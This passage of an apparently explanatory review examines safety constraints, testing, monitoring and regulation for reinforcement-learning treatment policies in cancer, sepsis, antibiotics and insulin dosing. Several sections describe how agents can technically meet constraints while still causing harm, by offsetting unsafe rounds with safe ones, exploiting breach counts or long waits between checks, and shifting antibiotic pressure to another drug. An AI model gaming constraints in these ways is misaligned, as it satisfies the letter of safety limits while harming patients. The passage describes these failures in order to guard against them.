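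Each patient receives only one of the two treatments, so nobody observes the other outcome. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume how strongly the two outcomes are correlated. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average and the outcomes of each treatment have a standard deviation of 2. Under their formula, surgery harms 36% of patients if the outcomes are uncorrelated, but 13% if the correlation is 0.9. The data cannot determine the correlation, and the team recommends trying a range of values.

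Their definition also includes only the outcome at the current step. Like the comparisons of week-long treatment courses, it would favor continuing a cancer drug over pausing it. Applying it to drug resistance would therefore require an outcome measured until the drug fails.

### Safe rounds that offset unsafe ones

In the earlier example of a toxicity budget of 0.1, the agent ended up giving a risky dose to every patient in one round out of ten and to nobody in the other nine. Whether this counts as a violation depends on the accounting, and Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, distinguish three approaches:

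- Cumulative violation adds excesses and shortfalls together. One round is 0.9 over budget and nine are 0.1 under, so the total is zero.
- Hard violation adds only the excesses. The total is 0.9 for every ten rounds, or 90 after 1,000 rounds.
- Zero violation requires every round to stay within budget.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) warned that the cumulative measure allows "error cancellations" and analysed the stricter measure. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual guarantees for methods with an adjustable multiplier cover only the final mixture of policies. A hospital that deployed only the last round's policy might get the one that gives everybody the risky dose.

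Safe rounds can offset unsafe ones in an average. This matters most if an agent keeps learning while it treats real patients, since unsafe rounds on simulated patients harm no one. Plotting the constrained quantity for each round would reveal the cycle between safe and unsafe rounds, which a running average would smooth out.

One remedy is to train with a stricter limit than necessary and relax it as evidence accumulates. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, prove that with such a shrinking margin the sum of all excesses over the true limit stays nearly constant, however long training continues. They mention automated anaesthesia as a case where a few severe breaches could cause irreversible harm. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee on reward. Their bound on the reward lost over T rounds grows as T to the power 5/6, while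 the bound for some methods with weaker safety guarantees grows as the square root of T. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 100,000 and 1,000 after a million rounds, though actual losses may be much smaller.

Yu and colleagues avoid violations in every round, with high probability, by adding an allowance for uncertainty to each estimated cost. Their agent has to start from a policy already known to be safe. The bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the gap between that policy's cost and the budget. With a budget of 0.10, the bound is five times as large for a starting policy with a cost of 0.09 as for one with a cost of 0.05. Standard care could serve as the starting policy, unless it is already close to the toxicity limit.

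Both methods prevent a low cost in one round from offsetting a high cost in another. But because they use the expected cost within each round, low costs for some patients can still offset high costs for others in that round.

Offsetting can also happen within one patient's treatment. If the budget is four units of toxicity over four months, an agent could withhold the drug for three months and then cause all four units in the fourth. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the expected cost (here, toxicity) at each step, so a light month cannot offset a heavy one.

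Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead limit the expected future cost after every history a patient could have had. The agent may then need to remember the patient's history. Suppose two patients have identical readings today, but one began treatment under a rule that allows no toxicity and the other under a rule that allows some. A policy based only on today's readings must treat them alike and so withhold the drug from both, whereas a policy that also uses their histories can treat the second patient. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. They can efficiently compute a nearly optimal policy with memory if they allow very small violations of the limits.

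### Thresholds and the time between checks

A constraint that only counts breaches treats small and large ones alike. If the limit is 100 mg, doses of 101 mg and 300 mg each count as one breach. An agent allowed one breach therefore has no reason to keep it small.

MedGym's sepsis cost has this form, so lactate levels of 4.1 and 12 mmol/L each count as one breach. Two constrained population agents with evenly spaced decisions kept patients in the safe range for similar shares of the time, 89.2% and 90.8%. But when the team added up how far lactate rose above the limit and for how long, the first agent's average was more than twice the second's (31.9 against 14.5). A simple count can miss a difference this large, but a handful of very ill patients could account for it, so the difference doesn't show that either agent exploited the threshold.

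The remedy is a cost that rises with the size of the breach. Wang and colleagues use one in a second version of the benchmark, for dangerously low blood pressure. The cost for lactate is zero below 2 mmol/L, 0.5 at 3 and 1 at 4, but it stops rising at 6, so further increases add nothing. A cost proportional to the excess also has a weakness, because the total is the same for ten patients who are each one unit over the limit as for one patient who is ten units over. Squaring the excess makes the cost of the single large breach ten times the combined cost of the ten small ones.

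A limit on only one side can also make a policy look safer than it is. In the blood-pressure version, the target is 65 to 80 mmHg, but reported safe time counts any pressure of at least 65. Ranking agents by safe time alone can therefore favor one that overshoots the target. One group-trained agent averaged 81.0 mmHg, above the target range, and scored 76.6% safe time. When the agent could choose its own timing, average pressure was 73.3 mmHg, inside the range, but safe time fell to 61.8%.

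The constraint also doesn't measure how long a breach lasts. In the sepsis version, some agents choose how long to wait before the next decision, from half an hour to 36 hours. The safety cost depends on the patient's state when a decision is due, and every decision has equal weight. Two breaches in 20 decisions exactly meet the constraint. If a 36-hour wait follows each breach, the patient could be above the lactate limit for 72 of the 96 hours and the policy would still comply.

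The results show only slight evidence of this. In five of six comparisons, constrained agents kept patients in the safe range for slightly less time when they chose their own timing. The largest drop was about three percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between patients. The team's reported safety measures avoid the problem because they cover the whole 96 hours, regardless of when decisions are made. A designer could also avoid the problem in training by penalizing each hour above the limit.

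### Moving the pressure to another drug

Limits on antibiotic use often apply to one drug at a time. With cross-resistance, an agent can obey the limit by switching to another drug and still maintain nearly the same selection pressure. In this invented example, each prescription adds 1 unit of pressure towards resistance to the drug given and 0.6 units towards resistance to the other drug.

| Per 100 patients | Before a cap on drug A | After the cap |
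|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions of A | 50 | 20 |
| Prescriptions of B | 50 | 80 |
| Pressure towards resistance to A | 80 | 68 |
| Pressure towards resistance to B | 80 | 92 |

The cap cuts prescriptions of drug A by 60%, but pressure towards resistance to A falls by only 15%, and pressure towards resistance to B rises by the same amount. In hospital data, this would appear as a sharp fall in one drug's use, a matching rise in another's, and little change in resistance to the first. To test whether agents learn this, researchers could add a cap on one drug to Lee and Blumberg's antibiotic simulator and compare resistance to both drugs.

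The designer can limit the total pressure on each drug, including what the other drug contributes. This requires an estimate of cross-resistance, which may change as new mutations spread. These limits can also conflict with the right to treatment. If neither drug's pressure may exceed 70, the agent can write at most 87 prescriptions per 100 patients. If 90 of those patients need treatment, no policy can stay within both limits and treat them all.

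### When the measured value is wrong

A limit on a measurement protects the patient only as well as the measurement tracks the patient's condition. If the tumour size estimated from PSA is 20% too low, for example, a tumour at 140% of its starting size will appear to be at 112% and fall within a limit of 120%.

Optimisation can make such errors worse. Suppose ten drug regimens all have a true toxicity of 0.06, the limit is 0.05, and random errors make some estimates too high and others too low. The agent can choose only regimens with an estimate of 0.05 or less, so any regimen it chooses is more toxic than estimated and exceeds the limit.

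Similarly, Yan and colleagues' sepsis agent without a guardian met its safety limits only in the patient model. MedGym's simulators may have a related weakness. The hospital records contain few laboratory values, and the team filled each gap by repeating the last result. The data used to build the simulators would therefore miss a brief rise in lactate between two blood tests.

If the treatments the agent chose cause more harm than predicted, but treatments in general do not, the agent may be favoring treatments whose harm was underestimated. To allow for this error, a designer can apply the limit to the top of the estimate's plausible range. The agent will then avoid poorly understood treatments, including some that are safe.

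### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

Instead of limiting an average, a designer can use a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the constrained quantity is too high for a patient. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, apply one at each time step and note that meeting a limit only on average is typically insufficient for engineering systems.

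Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, developed a dosing method that uses such a constraint at every decision. When the expected cost is known, their rule permits a dose a if

g(a) × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where g(a) is the dose's effect as a share of the full dose's effect, m is the patient's expected toxicity at full dose, κ reflects how much toxicity varies at random, δ is the permitted chance of a breach and τ is the limit.

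If the effect is proportional to the dose, a limit on expected toxicity allows the full dose for a patient with m = 0.4, κ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, because 0.4 is below 0.5. But if the variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of such patients would have toxicity above 0.5. With δ at 5%, the formula allows only 56% of the full dose. The chance of a breach is then about 0.7% rather than 5%, because the formula also covers other distributions.

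The risk of a breach also accumulates over a course of treatment. If each of 20 doses has an independent 5% chance of a breach, 64% of patients will have at least one. To keep the risk over the whole course below 5%, the designer could set δ to 0.25% for each dose, which lowers the permitted dose to 46%.

In practice m is unknown, so the method uses a cautious estimate that it updates after each decision. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, the method broke the limit 0.02% of the time, while one that limited only the expected cost broke it 13% to 24% of the time, depending on the limit. They used synthetic data and battery measurements, and left clinical tests for later. Their model treats each decision separately, so it cannot represent resistance that today's dose causes and that affects tomorrow's dose. It also assumes that a dose of zero is always safe. A zero dose avoids toxicity,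 but it can harm a patient by leaving an infection untreated.

### What tighter limits cost

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at every step | Offsetting a heavy dose with light ones | Small permitted doses that add up | Forbids a single heavy dose that a patient may need |
| Chance constraint | A good average despite frequent breaches | How severe the rare breaches are | Lower doses, even for patients who would tolerate more |
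| Separate limit for the worst-affected group | Concentrating harm in a known group | Harm in groups that nobody has defined | Enough patients in every group to measure the harm |
| Linked limits on several drugs | Moving selection pressure to another drug | Drugs outside the set | Possibly no policy that meets them all |

A designer will often need more than one of these limits. A limit on each step should be combined with a limit on the running total or on the patient's state, because an agent can give slightly too little at every step, as the simulated insulin agent did. Group limits require enough data from each group. To be 95% confident that severe toxicity affects fewer than 5% of a group, a hospital would need to see at least 59 patients in that group with no cases, which could take years for a rare genetic variant.

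Caution can also harm later patients. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) simulates early dose-finding trials of a new drug. Penalizing toxicity reduced the number of participants exposed to it, but the trials then identified the correct dose less often than standard designs did. Without the penalty, they did about as well as standard designs at identifying the dose, but more participants suffered toxicity. A wrong choice could leave later patients on a dose that is too weak or too toxic.

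A policy trained under a constraint may still be unsafe. In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models as general practitioners (GPs) with simulated patients based on real GP visits. One small model failed to refer 89.6% of the patients who needed a specialist. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 83.6%, and constrained training to 82.1%. The difference between the two kinds of training is about three of the 201 test patients who needed referral, which could easily be chance. Unnecessary referrals rose from 21.1% to 28.5% with ordinary training and to 26.1% with constrained training.

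Chen and colleagues state that their constrained method gives no formal guarantee. They also capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, so the penalty for missed referrals could stop rising while the agent was still missing them.

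## Testing a policy before and during clinical use

Constraints cover only harms that someone foresaw, so a hospital still has to test the finished policy. Drug resistance makes testing slow because the harm from a badly timed break in cancer treatment may not appear for two years, whereas an insulin dose takes effect within hours. The table lists six kinds of test, roughly in order of cost and risk to patients.

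| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show about late resistance |
|---|---|---|
| A different simulator | Whether the policy depends on one set of equations | Resistance that neither simulator includes |
| Wrong parameters | Whether the policy copes with unusual patients | Resistance that arises by another mechanism |
| Bad measurements | Whether noisy or late readings mislead the policy | Resistance that the measurement does not reflect |
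| Patient records | Whether similar decisions went well in the past | Effects of schedules that doctors never used, and harm after the records end |
| Silent running beside clinicians | Whether the software works on live data and gives sensible advice | Resistance that the policy's own doses would cause |
| Prospective trial | What happens to patients who receive the treatment | Resistance after follow-up ends, or in people outside the trial |

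### A different simulator

Testing an agent on the simulator that trained it cannot reveal mistakes in the simulator's equations. Gallagher and colleagues' agent still outperformed AT50 in two tumour models it had not trained on, which is better evidence than another good result on the original model. Browning and colleagues show why testing on other models matters even when a model closely fits a patient's records.

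Researchers simulated a patient on AT50 whose resistant cells divided half as fast during treatment. They then fitted the usual model, which assumes that the drug does not affect resistant cells. The fitted model reproduced the patient's response to AT50 well, but its predictions for continuous treatment and for a cycle of 100 days on and 100 days off were unreliable.

The fitted model has only one growth rate for resistant cells, so fitting it produces an average of the true rates on and off the drug, weighted by the time spent on each. Suppose resistant cells grow at 0.010 per day on the drug and 0.020 off it. If the patient was on the drug half the time, the fitted rate is 0.015. Under a policy that treats only 30% of the time, the true average is 0.3 × 0.010 + 0.7 × 0.020 = 0.017. The simulator would underestimate resistant growth and make the policy with longer breaks look better than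 it is, even if the model were fitted to more data from the same schedule.

Even when a model's equations are right, one of its parameters may be hard to estimate from patient records. When adaptive therapy works, resistant cells are too few to affect the total burden much, so PSA readings contain little information about how fast those cells grow. Browning and colleagues prove that this information shrinks with the square of the resistant share, so with a tenth as many resistant cells, the readings contain about a hundredth as much. A simulator fitted only to successful AT50 patients is therefore a poor guide to when resistance will take over. Records of continuous treatment are also limited, because they never show how fast sensitive cells regrow during a pause. The most useful records come from on-off schedules during which the resistant population was small at some times and large at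 others.

### Wrong parameters

In an October 2026 study, Xie and colleagues treat each patient as a hidden type described by four numbers: the initial counts of sensitive and resistant cells, the strength of competition between them, and their growth speed. The agent never receives these numbers and has to infer the patient's type from its own past decisions and monthly PSA readings, which are given relative to the pretreatment level.

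The simulator uses the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the AT50 trial:

dS/dt = rₛS × (1 − (S + R)/(K(1 − 0.95u)))

dR/dt = rᵣR × (1 − (6S + R)/K)

Here u is 1 during treatment and 0 during a pause, so treatment cuts the room available to sensitive cells by 95%. The 6 is the competition ratio fitted to the trial. The resistant population shrinks whenever 6S + R exceeds K. When there are few resistant cells, this happens if sensitive cells fill more than about a sixth of the capacity.

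The parameters come from the PSA records of 32 men, 17 from the AT50 trial and 15 who received continuous treatment. The team fitted initial cell counts separately for each man but assumed that all 32 share the same competition strength and growth speed. It created training patients by multiplying the fitted cell counts by random factors. The agent trained for 2,000 rounds with 512 new patients in each, about a million in total.

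In 1,000 new simulated patients, progression-free time averaged 50.35 months under the agent and 29.58 months under AT50. The agent also gave about twice as many separate courses of treatment (12.9 per patient against 6.2), so its courses and breaks were shorter. The team counted a patient as harmed if his cancer progressed more than three months earlier than it would have on continuous treatment. By that measure, the agent harmed 0.2% of patients and AT50 harmed 28.4%.

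Simulated patients on AT50 took abiraterone in only 28.7% of months, while men on AT50 in the trial were on the drug 54% of the time. The trial's confirming scans, which kept some men on the drug for longer, may explain part of the gap. The agent therefore beat a schedule that used less of the drug than the trial's did.

This first agent trained with a single competition strength and growth speed, both estimated from few patients. To prepare an agent for errors in these estimates, the team trained others against shifting tumour dynamics:

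1. Before training, the program draws 32 pairs of multipliers, one for competition strength and one for growth speed. Each pair gives a slightly different version of the tumour model.
2. Every month, the patient's tumour follows one of these versions, usually picked at random.
3. In a set share of months, an adversary picks the version instead, aiming to lower the agent's reward.
4. The agent learns to earn as much as it can despite the adversary.

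The table gives mean progression-free months. The last row is the agent whose adversary chose in 25% of months during training.

| Policy | Model as fitted | Random versions | Adversary in 25% of months | Adversary in every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 16.11 | 15.68 | 12.72 |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 19.04 | 17.92 | 11.65 |
| Standard agent | 50.35 | 45.74 | 39.12 | 17.46 |
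| Agent trained against shifts | 48.77 | 53.31 | 46.57 | 23.26 |

Training against shifts lost 1.58 months in the model as fitted, and between 1.58 and 2.22 months across the three versions of the method. That loss is small compared with the gain of more than seven months when the parameters vary. The random versions of the model were slightly more favorable to patients on average, because sensitive cells suppressed resistant ones more strongly. The standard agent still did worse, apparently because it had adapted too closely to the one pair of values it trained on.

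The team repeated the tests with 32 new pairs of multipliers. The agents trained against shifts again did better than the standard agent at every level. But when the adversary chose every month, the lead of the agent shown in the table fell from 5.8 months to 1.9, so part of its protection against the worst case was specific to the versions it had trained on.

All these tests change two numbers but keep the same equations. They do not include a drug that slows resistant cells, as in Browning and colleagues' example, or a tumour that develops a new mechanism of resistance during treatment. *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy* has the same limit. It trained an agent on an average patient and tested it on 200 virtual patients with altered parameters. The agent used bone-marrow readings to adjust the dose and did better than schedules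 from optimal control. But the tumour model has no resistant cells, so the study did not test whether the agent can keep a drug effective.

### Errors in the tumour marker

Xie and colleagues also tested the policies with inaccurate PSA readings, adding a new random error of up to about 20% in either direction each month. An error of this size is realistic, since two PSA results have to differ by about 19% before a doctor can distinguish a real change from normal variation.

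| Policy | Mean months, exact PSA | Mean months, PSA errors |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 16.46 |
| Standard agent | 50.35 | 32.96 |
| Agent trained against shifts | 48.77 | 38.65 |
| Agent trained with PSA errors | 45.94 | 44.49 |

With errors in the readings, AT50 lost almost all its advantage over continuous treatment. It restarts the drug only when a reading reaches the pretreatment level, but a tumour at 120% of its starting size can give a reading of 98%, so the pause continues and the disease progresses. The errors raised the share of patients harmed from 28.4% to 43.8% under AT50, and from 0.2% to 14.4% under the standard agent. The agent trained with errors harmed 2.0% of patients, but it lost 4.4 months when readings were exact.

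Browning and colleagues found that noisy readings did much less harm. In simulations based on one patient's records, AT50's median time to progression was about the same with noisy readings as with exact ones. The definition of progression probably accounts for much of the difference from Xie and colleagues' result. Browning and colleagues, unlike Xie and colleagues, count progression only if the tumour is growing during treatment, so a late restart does not shorten the time to progression as long as the drug still works.

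The two teams also model the errors differently. Xie and colleagues draw each month's error independently, so an agent can partly average the errors out over several readings. In Browning and colleagues' model, PSA can stay too low for months, which an agent could easily wrongly treat as a sign that the tumour is responding. A cancer can also progress on scans without any rise in PSA, so an agent that relies on PSA would need regular scans as a check.

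### Estimating a policy's value from patient records

Simulated tests depend on a model of the disease, whereas off-policy evaluation uses records of real patients. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. Each patient's weight is the product, over all decisions, of

(probability that the policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that doctors take it)

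and the estimate is the average of weight times outcome.

For example, suppose doctors treat with probability 0.8 each month and pause with probability 0.2. A new policy always pauses in the first month and treats in the second. Of 100 patients, about 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 will have followed this schedule. Each of them gets a weight of 1/0.16 = 6.25, and the other 84 get zero. If 12 of the 16 stayed free of progression, the estimated progression-free rate under the new policy is 12 × 6.25/100 = 75%.

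Suppose that for a year the policy alternates between pausing and treating. The chance that a patient's record matches all 12 decisions is 0.16⁶, about one in 60,000. With 10,000 records, there is an 85% chance that none match, which makes the estimate zero. If one patient matches and did well, the estimate is about 600%. The method is correct on average, but any single estimate is useless. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%, but the estimate would still rest on one patient.

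Researchers can detect this problem by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, the effective sample size is about 1.2 patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), on drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. The commonly recommended minimum is 10%.

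Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how estimates of a policy's value from past patient records can mislead. They trained a sepsis policy that chose fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight in the estimate, and these patients had unusually short stays. One estimator ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, because the only records that matched it came from patients who were less ill to begin with and needed neither fluids nor vasopressors.

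Weighting also cannot correct for factors missing from the records. If doctors pause a drug mainly in men who look well, and nobody records how the men looked, pausing will seem to keep men well. The main alternative is to fit a model of patients and run the policy in it, which gives steadier but often overly optimistic estimates. In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, the learned policy scored about 70 in the model, although a policy that prevented every death would score only about 50 unless it also shortened stays. "Doubly robust" estimators combine the two approaches, but they can still be too optimistic if the model is. Agreement between estimators does not prove that their results are correct when all of them rely on the same incomplete records.

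Drug resistance makes it harder to test a policy on past patient records. A course of adaptive therapy involves dozens of monthly decisions, and most cancer records come from continuous treatment, so records that closely match the policy's decisions will be extremely rare. Records that end after 90 days don't include resistance that appears in the second year. With antibiotics, much of the harm from resistance falls on other patients, whose outcomes are in different records or aren't recorded at all.

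### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It learned to choose fluid and vasopressor doses from the records of 96,000 US patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The team estimated that the AI Clinician's choices were better on average than doctors', and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

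Three of the AI Clinician's authors also co-wrote the paper by Gottesman and colleagues, which warns against judging a policy by how mortality varies with the gap between recommended and actual doses. Their learned policy produced the expected U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero, but choosing doses at random and never treating produced similar curves. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will seem to match the doses that survivors received.

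Their policy also recommended very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With almost no data on untreated patients, the agent estimated that a rarely tried action might be better. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, raised the same concern about the AI Clinician itself. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises their argument that common treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low rewards, while rare ones can have high but noisy estimates. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, responded to wider interest in the work with a fuller account of their method.

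In 2026, researchers are still developing sepsis policies mainly from records. Yan and colleagues' guardian keeps a policy close to recorded treatment, which addresses rare actions but not missing information. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) uses language models but also selects its policy offline. Developers usually sort records into fixed time steps, such as four hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports that, in a simulated trial, policies developed this way coped poorly with irregular timing, and that standard tests on records sorted in the same way could not detect the fault.

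### Silent running beside clinicians

A hospital can run a policy on live patient data without letting it affect treatment. The AI Clinician's developers did a version of this in the XP1 study, at four intensive-care units in two NHS trusts. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* lists confirming that the software was robust and technically reliable among the study's aims. The researchers showed batches of pseudonymised patient data to off-duty clinicians. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan for the next study, XP2, to run the system in real time on bedside computers, again in four units.

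Silent running can expose missing data, delayed laboratory results and advice that clinicians consider dangerous. It reveals much less about a long course of treatment, because patients still receive the doctor's schedule. If an agent would pause abiraterone in month three but the doctor continues it, then by month six the agent is advising on a tumour that has had three more months of treatment than the agent would have given. The hospital learns whether the agent's next decision looks sensible, but not whether its whole schedule would have delayed resistance.

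Seeing AI advice may affect clinicians in ways that a count of accepted recommendations misses. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) asked critical-care physicians to choose from a grid of treatments that experts had scored. The researchers separated choices that matched the AI's advice from choices next to it on the grid and from all others. They also compared how often physicians chose the best treatment with how often they would have done so by always following the advice. A hospital could use the same method on test cases before using the advice with real patients.

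### Prospective trials

Clinical testing has gone further for insulin dosing than for cancer or infection treatment, probably because glucose responds quickly and doctors can correct a poor dose within a day. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a feasibility trial in 16 patients, whose mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L with no severe hypoglycaemia. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from closer attention or other care.

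Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, ran a randomised trial of an AI dosing system, though they do not describe it as reinforcement learning. For five days, either the system or senior physicians set insulin doses for 149 hospital patients. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the physicians. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The interval's lower bound was above the preset margin of −6 points, so the system was non-inferior, but the trial did not show that it was better. Physicians reviewed every recommendation from the system and adopted 752 of 760.

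*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* used records and clinicians' ratings to test an insulin policy that has not reached this stage. The policy's estimated lead over clinicians fell from 1.29 reward points in internal testing to 0.39 in an outside group of patients, which is a good reason to test on more than one hospital's data.

The teams that trained agents to manage resistance in cancer and infection, from Engelhardt in 2019 to Xie and colleagues in 2026, reported results only for simulated patients or bacteria. The randomised adaptive-therapy results due in 2027 will be for a fixed rule, AT50. A clear failure of AT50 would still cast doubt on the tumour models used to train learned policies.

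A trial of a learned cancer policy would have to last much longer than five days. In the AT50 trial, median time to progression was 14.3 months even with continuous treatment. A six-month trial might well have made continuous treatment look better, because continuous treatment shrinks the tumour most at first. Researchers could measure resistant cells in blood or biopsies along the way, but would still need to follow patients until the drug failed. For antibiotics, a trial could randomise whole hospitals or wards and measure resistance in all their patients, including those the policy left untreated. Patients moving between hospitals would make the groups harder to compare.

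*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review from September 2026, sets out six rungs for judging this progress: a clinically sensible problem, data that can support the comparison, an estimate of the policy's value, stress tests, a prospective study and monitoring after launch. The review calls the field "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". This single-author narrative review does not count the studies at each rung, but the evidence on resistance fits its judgement. Xie and colleagues ran serious stress tests, but only in a simulator. Sepsis policies have many value estimates from patient records, and insulin systems have small or short trials.

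The review also warns that a mathematical worst case is falsely reassuring if it leaves out the change that actually happens. This is a risk when the adversary can alter only growth and competition.

### What to monitor, and when to stop

A policy can become unsafe after a successful trial. New drugs, different patients or a new laboratory method may all change the data it receives, and the policy's own decisions change which patients doctors see later. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends tracking actions, outcomes, subgroups, uncertainty, overrides and data quality. For a drug that can lose its effect, the main checks might look like this:

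| What to monitor | Warning sign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | PSA falls less in each treatment cycle, or more random samples contain resistant bacteria | Test for resistant cells or strains and review the schedule |
| Deviations | The policy pauses or doses far more often than it did in testing | Restrict it to situations that testing covered |
| Overrides | Doctors reject much of the advice, or accept all of it without review | Examine individual cases and how the software presents its advice |
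| Subgroup harm | One group has more toxicity or earlier progression than expected | Suspend the policy for that group and investigate |

The hospital should set its stopping rules before launch, when nobody has a result to defend. Suppose 5% of patients normally have severe toxicity. Among the first 40 patients treated under the policy, we would expect two cases, and chance alone would produce six or more only about 1.4% of the time. Six cases would therefore be a reasonable point to stop and investigate. If the hospital checks after every few patients, it needs a stricter threshold, because repeated checks produce more false alarms. A single death that the policy may have caused should trigger a review whatever the count.

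By the time more patients' cancers are progressing, many other patients may already have resistant tumours, and stopping the policy will not make those tumours sensitive again. Stopping rules should therefore use early signs of resistance, even though they are less certain. The hospital also needs a plan for patients who are partway through a pause in treatment when the policy stops, such as a clinic visit within days to decide whether to restart the drug.

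### Rules in the United States and the European Union

US law treats software that guides treatment as a medical device unless it meets several conditions. The software must support a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. A doctor could check a tumour-size threshold set for each patient fairly easily, but a neural network that outputs only a probability of treating would have more difficulty qualifying for this exemption. Software that controls a drug pump by itself would not qualify. For devices that need its authorisation, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for changes in advance, so a developer could retrain a policy within agreed limits.

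The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally at least class IIa. It is class IIb if its decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess software in all three classes, and manufacturers must keep collecting safety data after launch. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI in such devices, including risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, including a later start for some of the AI Act's requirements, so developers need to check which version applies.

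None of these provisions sets a minimum follow-up period for drug resistance. Developers and regulators have to set one for each product, and a policy like Xie and colleagues' would need years of follow-up.
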